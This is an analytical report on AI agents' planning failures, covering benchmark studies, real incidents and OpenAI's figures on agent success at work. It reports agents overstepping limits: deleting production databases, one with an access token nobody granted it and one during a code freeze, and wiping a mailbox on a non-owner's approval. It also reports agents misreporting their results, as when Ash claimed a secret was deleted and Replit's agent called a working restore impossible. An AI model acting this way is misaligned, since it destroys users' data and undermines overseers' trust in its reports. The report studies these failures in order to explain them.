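A planner can also make a capable model worse. On long Sokoban corridors, which need no foresight, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 78% alone and 20% with the planner. Gemini 3 Flash solved 76% alone and 68% with the planner. As in SokoBench's own tool condition, a correct plan is useless if it is based on a wrong description of the corridor.

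The same study shows why an aid's failure to help is weak evidence of a deep limit in the model. In a trip-planning test, the model has to arrange stays in several cities using only direct flights. GPT-5.4 solved 5% of these tasks alone and 3% with the planner, while Gemini 3 Flash solved 98%. The reference answers count a travel day as a day in both cities, but La Malfa and colleagues found that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only in the city of departure. If GPT-5.4 did the same, it was solving a different problem from the one the test scored, and a better planner couldn't help.

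### A whole plan or one step at a time

*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues at Megagon Labs, 2026) tested whether agents do better when they write a complete plan first, as they should if choosing one action at a time makes them short-sighted. The agents answered questions by querying databases or searching Wikipedia. One version chose each query after seeing the result of the last. The other wrote out all its queries in advance and made a new plan only when one failed.

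For most combinations of model and test, planning everything first and planning step by step were about equally accurate. GPT-5-mini, for example, answered 80% of GrailQA questions when it planned everything first and 78% when it planned step by step. Planning everything first typically used a third to a half as many tokens. Planning step by step generally did not do worse on questions that required longer chains of dependent queries, which is evidence against the idea that the method itself makes agents neglect later steps.

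Gemini 3 Flash was an exception. Planning step by step lowered its accuracy from 85% to 69% on GrailQA and from 75% to 58% on a similar test, GraphQ. The main problem was repetition. On GraphQ, it repeated a query in 36% of tasks when it worked step by step, and never when it planned ahead. Otani and colleagues suggest that having to write a complete new plan prompts the model to change its approach.

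Lost memory is another possible cause. In the step-by-step version, the model chose each query from the question and the earlier queries and results, apparently without access to its earlier reasoning. The ARC-AGI-3 harness comparison showed how much such a loss can hurt performance.

The opposite exception was Qwen3-235B, which did 10 percentage points better on the Wikipedia questions when working step by step. So the best method depends on the model and the task. The agents in these tasks only read data, so a badly ordered query wasted effort but couldn't destroy anything a later query needed.

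None of these studies cleanly tests external memory. FLARE stores past routes, but it does so to avoid scoring similar routes twice, and removing the store lowered accuracy only from 74.9% to 74.6%. Liu and colleagues' loop keeps short notes on completed goals, but they never tested it without the notes.

### Checks before acting in newer models

*Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested checks with GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting, using 200 tasks from each of two tool-use tests, BFCL and ToolSandbox. In the checked version, the model wrote a plan, and a verifier, also a language model, checked it for missing tools, unmet preconditions and values that no earlier step had produced. The model revised the plan if necessary and then carried it out. The researchers recorded whether the task succeeded and whether every tool call was valid when the model made it.

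| Version | BFCL, all calls valid | BFCL, task succeeded | ToolSandbox, all calls valid | ToolSandbox, task succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No separate plan | 69% | 61% | 74% | 59% |
| Unchecked plan | 47% | 94% | 48% | 69% |
| Checked plan | 94% | 94% | 94% | 63% |

On BFCL, the plan raised the success rate, and the check led the agent to make far fewer invalid calls along the way. With an unchecked plan, the agent made at least one invalid call in 106 runs and still succeeded in 88% of those runs, so the success rate alone doesn't reveal these errors. They do little harm when the tool just rejects the call, but an agent that relies on trial and error is dangerous where a mistake has lasting effects.

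The benefit disappeared on τ³-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. Checking a plan changed the share of fully valid runs by 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.8 to 3.0. It also added about 41,000 tokens and three minutes per task. GPT-5.4 had little room to improve, because 95% of its runs were fully valid without a plan. Rezaeian and colleagues also suggest that a plan made in advance soon goes out of date when a customer keeps adding information.

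Switching on the firewall can be an oversight even though it is a valid action, so a verifier would have to work out how it affects later steps to catch the lockout. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a simpler check that uses fixed rules instead of a model. For a shell command, it checks that the program exists, the command is well formed and the options are real, and it can abstain when the result is uncertain. These rules would catch a mistyped option but not the lockout.

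Models can also overlook requirements when they write the checks. In one task from *VerifierBench* (2026), a program had to confirm that an agent had changed a user's location but not the name or email address. Claude Opus 4.8's program didn't properly check those last two fields, and it accepted 12 of 18 wrong results. Kimi K3's accepted only two. GPT-5.6 Sol's rejected all six correct results because it couldn't read the input. This single task was chosen to illustrate different kinds of error, so it doesn't show how often models overlook requirements in their checks.

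Some newer models find a missing step without any added check. In one case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), an agent had to look up an internal record before it could verify and cancel a booking. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 failed, while Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and eight other models passed. But a model can identify a required check and still not follow it. In another case, the instructions required the agent to confirm a user's identity with a particular tool before cancelling. Opus 4.7 identified the requirement but confirmed the identity another way and cancelled, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 cancelled without confirming it. Only GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 stopped because the verification failed.

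## Incidents in which agents damaged what they depended on

None of the studies that classified failed runs measured how often agents destroy something they still need for their plan. Reports of real accidents rarely give a rate either, but the better reports record what the agent did and what it had already seen, so readers can often judge whether it could have foreseen the damage.

### An agent that stops its own process

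In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to write software that analyses fruit fly experiments, from raw video to final statistics. In 2 of 27 trials, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6 shut itself down partway through the job. The steps below come from one of those trials.

| Step | Action |
|---|---|
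| 79–81 | Lists the running Python processes and stops one of them by its number, 3578 |
| 151 | Starts its analysis program, fly_pipeline.py, in the background and learns that the process number is 6230 |
| 162 | Decides to make the program faster |
| 163 | Stops every process whose entry in the list contains "fly_pipeline" |

The process list shows the command that started each process. The command that started Claude Code included the full text of the task, which named the script, so step 163 stopped the agent as well as the analysis program.

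The agent had what it needed to avoid this from step 151 onwards. It could have stopped process 6230 alone, as it had done with process 3578 about 80 steps earlier, and the agent itself would have kept running. It could also have run the search without the stop command to see which processes matched. An agent has little reason to expect its own instructions to appear in a list of processes, but checking the list would have revealed them.

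The command at step 163 does exclude one unwanted match, the search program itself. Administrators' scripts routinely include that exclusion, so the agent may have repeated a familiar formula without working out what else would match.

Horstmann and colleagues class this as a failure of the framework, and a harness that kept the task text out of the command line would prevent this particular accident. But users of coding agents from GitHub and Google have described similar accidents, in which the agent stopped every process of a common type, including the one it was running in. A model isn't always responsible when an agent shuts down, though. Anthropic's release notes for Claude Code mention a bug that made a background program shut down itself and every running agent about every 50 seconds.

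Two trials in 27 is 7%, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 24%. The risk each time an agent stops processes by name is probably higher than the rate per trial, because in many trials the agent may never need to do this.

### Files moved into a folder that didn't exist

In July 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. According to the AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI* page, he reported that the agent's command to create a folder failed, the agent carried on as if the command had worked, and its next commands overwrote all but one of his files.

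Moving files can destroy them if the destination folder doesn't exist. Suppose an agent tries to move files A, B and C, one after another, into a missing folder called "project". The system can treat "project" as a new name for each file. A is renamed "project", then B takes the same name and replaces A, and C replaces B, so only C is left.

Every move required the destination folder to exist, and the agent had just received the result of the command meant to create it. Listing the folder's contents before the first move would have exposed the failure. The agent could still have caught it after the first move without losing any files, because that move only renames a file and the loss begins with the second. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse* notes that Gupta's original post is no longer online, which makes it harder to establish how clearly the system had reported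 the error.

### A guard against the wrong kind of link

In another accident, an agent anticipated a danger and still failed to avoid it. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, a developer asked Claude Code to make eleven repairs to software for analysing stock options, and told it to work on copies and leave the original files alone. Ten repairs went well. For the eleventh, the agent had to replace an old test copy that contained 614 "junctions", Windows folders that look ordinary but lead to another place on the computer, in this case to the live files.

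The agent wrote a script to clear out the old copy. The script removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds, of which only 7,332 belonged to the test copy. It also deleted the local Git history, which the developer could otherwise have used to recover earlier versions.

Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, a Czech account of the case, adds that the script had a guard against following symbolic links. The guard didn't catch junctions, which also point to other locations but which Windows handles differently. The agent had evidently considered that a clean-up might delete files outside the test copy, but it was wrong about which links its guard would stop. That was a gap in knowledge as much as in foresight. Still, the agent could have had the script list the files before deleting them, and tens of thousands of unexpected paths would have been hard to miss.

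### A mailbox wiped to protect a secret

The fullest record of this kind of failure is *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026). Twenty AI researchers, many of them trying to make something break, spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts, a chat server and unrestricted access to their own virtual machines. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness. One agent, Ash, used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

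1. A researcher who was not Ash's owner gave it a fictional password to keep secret, and later asked it to delete the email concerned.
2. Ash had no tool for deleting email. It suggested other solutions, but the researcher kept pressing.
3. Ash offered to reset the whole email account on its machine, which it described as a "nuclear" option. The researcher approved. Ash asked again, and the researcher approved again.
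4. The reset wiped Ash's local mail set-up, so Ash lost access to its email.
5. Ash reported that the secret was gone. Its owner then found the email still sitting in the mailbox on the website of Proton, the mail provider.

Ash gave up its email access and gained nothing. The plan could work only if the local set-up held the message, which Ash could have checked at any time before step 4. Ash was using a Proton account, and a mail provider normally keeps messages on its own servers.

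Shapira and colleagues compare the incident to the frame problem, the old difficulty in AI of representing what an action changes and what it leaves alone. In their reading, Ash didn't realise that wiping the mail system would also stop its owner from using it. But in step 3 Ash called the option nuclear and twice sought approval, so it seems to have foreseen at least some of the harm. It overlooked that the reset would leave the email where it was. It also sought approval from the wrong person. The owner knew nothing about the reset and later had to reinstall the mail system by hand.

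In another test, a researcher asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and to monitor that file. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and said the setup was complete. The researcher then asked what would happen with ten such files. Ash correctly predicted wasted resources, conflicts between the scripts and trouble shutting them down later, but it left both scripts running and offered to build a bigger version.

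This is close to the test suggested for the firewall agent, in which an experimenter asks about the consequence after the agent has acted. Ash could trace the consequence once someone asked, so it had the ability. But the request also had no end point, and a person might have read it as a request for permanent monitoring too.

The study's best-known storage failure is weaker evidence. A researcher asked two agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to remember all their conversations, then sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, until the mail server stopped working. The agents kept a file on the researcher that grew with each exchange, and they didn't warn their owner about the storage they were using. But the incoming attachments, not this file, overwhelmed the mail server, and roughly 100 megabytes of unwanted mail could fill a small mailbox whether an agent or a person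 was reading it.

### One call that deleted a company's data

In April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Crane, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

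The agent was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found that some login details didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the system, using an access token (a kind of password for programs) that it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live data and the recent backups, and a single request deleted all of it in nine seconds.

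After finding the token, the agent should have checked what was on the volume and who used it before sending the deletion request. It could presumably have looked up both. Its own task may not have needed the live database, in which case it overlooked a consequence of its plan rather than something the plan depended on.

People had also put few safeguards in place against that mistake. The token was created for managing web domains, and The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* reports that the company hadn't realised how much access it gave. Railway's interface carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*. PocketOS had to use a three-month-old backup until Railway restored the data from off-site copies. Crane blames both the agent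 and Railway, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, and that seems right. Whatever the agent foresaw, it also had no authority to use a token that nobody had given it for the job.

Newer models can still mistake live systems for test systems. Antipov (July 2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 had destroyed a live database, taking it for a test one. That agent had unrestricted permissions too, and the backups saved only part of the data.

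### Amazon's thirteen-hour outage

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, lost a customer-facing service for 13 hours. Reuters, summarising a *Financial Times* report, says engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

Amazon disputes that AI caused the outage. It blames "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with manual action. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon also said that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, The Decoder reports. Kiro normally needs approval from two people to push changes, according to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, but it was working with its operator's permissions.

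Amazon's explanation covers why the deletion could take effect, but not why Kiro tried to delete the environment. Rebuilding from scratch is often a sensible way to fix a test environment, but it is reckless on a system that customers are using. We can't call the deletion a planning oversight without knowing whether Kiro could have seen which kind of system it was working on. AWS never released its internal report on the cause, and the *Financial Times* relied on four unnamed people, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

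### Oversights, breaches and permissions

| Case | Planning oversight? | Broken instruction? | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code stops itself | Yes | None reported | A harness that exposed the task text in the process list |
| Gemini CLI and the missing folder | Yes | None reported | Nothing obvious |
| Claude Code and the junctions | Partly, along with a gap in knowledge | Yes, but apparently not knowingly | No remote backup |
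| Ash resets its email | Yes, about where the email was stored | Unclear; it obeyed someone other than its owner | No tool for deleting email; unrestricted access |
| PocketOS | Probably | It used a token without authority | An overpowered token, no confirmation, backups on the same volume |
| Kiro | Unknown | None reported | Broader permissions than intended |

None of these is a clear case of an agent that foresaw the damage and went ahead against orders. An earlier accident may be closer to that. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent from Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software. If the agent still had the freeze instruction in its context, it shouldn't have made any change, whether or not it foresaw the damage.

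Excessive permissions and planning oversights can both contribute to the same incident. An oversight can lead an agent to issue a bad command, and the agent's permissions determine how much damage that command can do. If the PocketOS agent had been given a token with narrower permissions, it would have made the same mistake, but the command would have failed with an error.

The missed fact was also close to the moment it mattered, wherever the record is detailed enough to tell. Claude Code used the unsafe search 12 steps after it learned the safe process number. Gemini CLI's failed command came just before the moves that depended on it. Ash and the clean-up script could have found the facts they needed with one look-up. These accidents resemble those in Miró López-Feliu and colleagues' tests, where agents changed the simulated world without inspecting it first. They are evidence that agents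 take destructive actions without checking, but they provide very little evidence of a limit on long-horizon reasoning.

### What incident reports leave out

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from Cyera, a company that sells AI security products, lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. We can't calculate an accident rate from this list because it leaves out the sessions in which nothing went wrong. The rate would be about one in 5,300 if the cases came from a million agent sessions, and one in 5.3 million if they came from a billion. Many accidents surely also go unreported.

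Dramatic failures are also much more likely to become public. The post about the 48,218 lost files drew more than 1,400 responses in five days before it disappeared from Reddit. The ten successful repairs became public only because the eleventh failed. Shapira and colleagues deliberately looked for failures, and state that they weren't trying to estimate how often failures happen. Horstmann and colleagues' figure of 2 in 27 is more useful because they counted the trials in which the agent didn't stop itself.

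An agent's later explanation of its actions is weak evidence about their cause, and the commands it ran and their outputs are much better evidence. A language model asked why it deleted a database writes a plausible answer from the text in its context, including the accusation, and may have no access to what produced the original command. Agents have also misreported the results of their actions. Ash falsely reported that the secret was gone, and ITPro describes how Replit's agent told its user that restoring the database was impossible, although the restore then worked. The Verge advises caution about the PocketOS incident because some of the details come from the chatbot.

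The number of accidents also depends on how people use agents. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude Code lets users decide when the agent must ask for permission, but that some programmers let it act more freely to save time. One developer, Grigorev, told the magazine that he hoped others would learn from "mistakes I made" and add safeguards. If more people grant such freedom, accidents will become more common even if the agents don't get worse at planning.

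Engineers also delete the wrong database, and it is unknown whether agents do so more often. The closest thing to a comparison is Amazon's remark in the *Financial Times* report *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* that it hadn't seen evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Amazon makes Kiro and published no figures, and its remark doesn't establish that it counted the mistakes.

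No published study seems to compare the rates directly. A fair comparison would need to match the conditions, count attempts as well as losses, use systems that the researchers could restore, and record the total number of jobs so that rates could be calculated. It would also need to report speed, because a person deleting 48,000 files by hand would probably notice something wrong before the end, while the script finished in under two minutes.

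## Success rates in real work

Accident reports leave out the jobs that went well, but OpenAI has published figures on both successes and failures from the agents its researchers use every day. The figures show how often agents finish ordinary work and how much that rate varies with the kind of work. They don't show how often an agent destroys something it still needs.

### How OpenAI counted

For its first report, in September 2026, OpenAI studied tasks that its researchers had given to coding agents. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and any point on its graph based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

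This method is looser than METR's, which uses fixed tasks and, where possible, times people doing them. If a month had 40 successes, 40 failures and 20 uncertain outcomes, for example, OpenAI would report a success rate of 50%, although the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The researchers also chose which tasks to delegate. The advantage is that nobody cleaned up the tasks for a test.

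In the November report, OpenAI estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. These figures cover whatever agents the researchers were using at the time, so they can't be credited to a single model.

Success also varied widely by kind of work.

| Kind of work | Completed without help |
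|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

A training run is the long computation in which a model learns, and inference and serving code runs the finished model for users. The figures for technical questions and environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the August to October figures for the broader categories of communication, analysis and infrastructure.

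Monitoring a run can take days, but it mostly consists of repeated checking and reporting, and one bad reading doesn't necessarily affect the next. Launching a run requires the data, code, settings and hardware to be in place beforehand, so one missed precondition can make it fail. The gap between 79% and 35% is therefore what we would expect if planning oversights were a common cause of failure. Launching a run might also require more knowledge of OpenAI's systems, or the monitoring tasks might be shorter, and either could produce the same gap, since the rates by kind of work don't control for task length.

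According to the September report, researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months. The count doesn't show whether they were correcting a bad plan, supplying a fact the agent couldn't have known, or changing the request.

An agent with a low unaided success rate can still be useful. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports an internal poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with OpenAI's newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. More than two thirds of the researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak. Someone who works this way loses little by discarding a bad result, as long as they notice that it is bad.

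### Nine minutes at Google, sixteen at OpenAI

Google DeepMind published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model in October 2026, but it covered only one period. *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), by the technology writer Ramez Naam, uses both companies' data to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do at work. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

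Naam compares these figures with an extrapolation from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% time horizon roughly doubles with every five points on the index. For the newest models, this trend predicts horizons of nearly nine hours at OpenAI, 33 times the figure above, and just over six hours at Google, 41 times the figure above. Naam adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon lengthened much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict.

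Argon scored 77.9% on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained*. But some Google staff doubt that such scores match what the model can do, especially in programming, according to a Bloomberg story summarised in iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky*. In its safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research, although agents were automating some parts of it.

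OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check of Naam's figure. METR's formula for the chance of success has two unknowns, the 50% horizon and the slope, so two success rates determine both. The table places each group of tasks at its geometric midpoint, 2 hours 50 minutes for the shorter group and 5 hours 39 minutes for the longer.

| Month (2026) | Success, 2–4 hours | Success, 4–8 hours | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
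|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 min | 13 min |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2 h 13 min | 16 min |

The 80% values lie far outside the range of the data, so their close agreement with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck. The implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is not much slower than METR's trend. The implied 80% horizon barely moved over the same period. OpenAI's agents were thus improving quickly on long tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones, and how fast progress looks depends on which success rate we choose.

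October's values are also similar to the 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes that METR measured for GPT-5 in August 2025. By this rough comparison, performance on real work at OpenAI lagged performance on METR's tests by a little over a year.

### How much of the gap is measurement?

One reply to Naam is that researchers give their agents harder tasks as the agents get better. In an invented example, agents in March succeed on 60% of routine three-hour tasks and 10% of awkward ones, and 90% of the tasks are routine. By October they succeed on 80% and 30%, but only half of the tasks are routine. The overall success rate is 55% in both months, even though the agents improved by 20 percentage points on each kind of task.

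OpenAI found in September that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level work. But longer tasks are counted in a different time group, so they can't lower the success rate for three-hour tasks. The reply holds only if delegated tasks of the same length have become harder. They may instead have become easier, since researchers may have learned which jobs to keep for themselves. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) points out that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the improvement.

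A stronger reply is that some requests are vague or impossible, which lowers success on tasks of every length. If one request in five were impossible, no agent could succeed more than 80% of the time, even on one-minute tasks. Removing those requests from OpenAI's October figures would raise the implied 50% horizon from 2 hours 13 minutes to about 4 hours, and the implied 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about 44. A modest number of impossible tasks can therefore greatly shorten an 80% horizon.

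Naam accepts this point, and the 16-minute figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faulty tools. But a vague request doesn't always excuse the agent. If it guesses when it could have asked for clarification, as a colleague would, it has missed information it could have obtained.

Human timings also differ. METR times people who are generally skilled but new to the task, while OpenAI's estimates are for work in its own laboratory. Naam cites estimates that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. With a tenfold difference, a job that takes an OpenAI engineer 16 minutes would take one of METR's testers 2 hours 40 minutes. The gap would then shrink from 33-fold to about threefold at OpenAI, and from 41-fold to about fourfold at Google.

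Naam considers the remaining difference important, but a factor of three or four could easily be noise. The benchmark figure is extrapolated from an index, and small changes in success on short tasks can change an 80% horizon severalfold. However, a factor of ten is the top of the range for the expert's advantage, and a more typical value would leave a larger gap.

In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania uses Naam's chart to answer a critic who infers from benchmark trends that very powerful AI is close. The chart is a good reason not to read METR's horizons as predictions about office work. It is much weaker evidence that the underlying progress isn't real, since OpenAI's workplace figures also show rapid growth at 50% success.

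### What mathematics provides

The same month, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. A version of the proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut that version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

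Each part of a proof depends on earlier parts, as the steps of a plan do. A line of Lean isn't the same as an action in the world, but 76,000 lines that all fit together are hard to reconcile with a general inability to track dependencies over a long task. Yet models of the same generation fail at some jobs that take an engineer 15 minutes, and the reason isn't obvious at first.

Part of the answer is that the statement of a mathematical problem such as the Riemann hypothesis, together with the definitions and axioms behind it, contains everything needed to decide whether a proof is right. In real work, some of the relevant information may exist only in a colleague's memory or a server's default settings. For example, an engineer who asks an agent to speed up serving code may not mention that another team relies on its current output format, because everyone on the engineer's own team already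 knows.

Proofs can also be checked unusually well. Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, so a model that overlooks a condition gets an error immediately. Lean can't tell whether someone has translated the original question correctly, so people still have to check the statement. But because Lean checks every step, Claude could safely remove more than 99% of a proof, trying shorter arguments and discarding any that Lean rejected. An agent that shortened a company's software by the same proportion would have only the company's tests to rely on, and these rarely cover everything the users need.

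Failed attempts at a proof also do no harm, so an agent can make many, whereas the firewall agent gets only one. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 500 attempts will produce at least one success 99.3% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, but a checker still turns a low success rate into a reliable result, though this takes more computation. A published proof is therefore little guide to how often the model failed along the way, while OpenAI's workplace figures count every failure. The proof also had a human co-author, so it isn't comparable to a task that an agent completed alone.

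Mathematics looks more like office work when proofs aren't formally checked. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released many mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many, but not all, of the proofs. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and revised 14 others. The sign error was a slip, but it damaged later work much as an agent's early mistake does.

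Developers can also train models on checkable work. Reinforcement learning requires a way to tell success from failure, and Newsroom America notes that this is hard to provide when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. So models may do better at mathematics partly because they have had more useful practice, as well as because each problem is easier to check.

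Some office work shares these features. Google's Argon agents are helping to translate large programs from C and C++ into Rust, a newer programming language, including projects of more than 800,000 lines. The old program specifies what the new one has to do, the Rust compiler rejects many kinds of error, and the old version can stay in use until the new one works. Google hasn't published a success rate for this work that can be compared with the nine-minute figure, but the rate is probably much higher than for vaguer requests of the same length.

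### How much of the gap is planning?

OpenAI's figures don't include the causes of failures, but the failure rate on short tasks gives a rough bound on how many failures come from limits on long-horizon reasoning. By Naam's adjusted estimate, at least a fifth of OpenAI's 16-minute tasks fail. Tasks that short require little long-horizon reasoning, so these failures must have another cause, which could be missing context, a careless slip, a faulty tool or a short-range oversight like the firewall lockout.

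If the same causes also spoil a fifth of the longer tasks, they would account for 20 percentage points of the 54% failure rate that agents had on two-to-four-hour tasks in October. The other 34 points would come from problems that grow with task length. These include lost memory, accumulated slips and often harder content, as well as any limit on planning. On this estimate, a planning limit could explain at most about three fifths of the failures, and probably explains much less.

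Weak checking seems to matter a great deal. TechRadar reports that work OpenAI's agents present as finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. In such cases the agent stopped because it treated the job as done when it wasn't, not because it lacked a next step. A better test of the result would often have revealed the mistakes.

The same article lists experiment planning and research judgement among the agents' weaknesses. Planning an experiment largely means deciding which question is worth the computing time, and an agent can choose the wrong question even if it foresees everything the experiment requires. OpenAI's researchers also do most of this work themselves. In the September report, high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that agents produced. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the same division of labour in a March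 2026 interview, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*. He let agents do in a weekend the experiment coding that had once taken a week, but wouldn't let them design a whole system.

The clearest signs of poor planning come from open-ended work. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a Princeton-led team gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing to answer them. The original authors rejected both of the papers the agents wrote.

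Missing context explains little of what went wrong. The agents could see how much of their budget they had used, and the researchers had encouraged them to spend it, yet both runs ended with less than half of it spent and hours remaining. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day, after testing promising ideas on poor or artificial data, and never fundamentally changed direction again. Their own AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of running better experiments.

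Two runs is a very small sample, and the experts knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Still, an agent that stops with half its budget unused, after reading a list of its paper's faults, has the information it needs but fails to use it in planning. OpenAI's shorter tasks seldom show this weakness because a researcher has already decided what to do. In those tasks, missing context and poor checking probably cause more of the failures than planning does.
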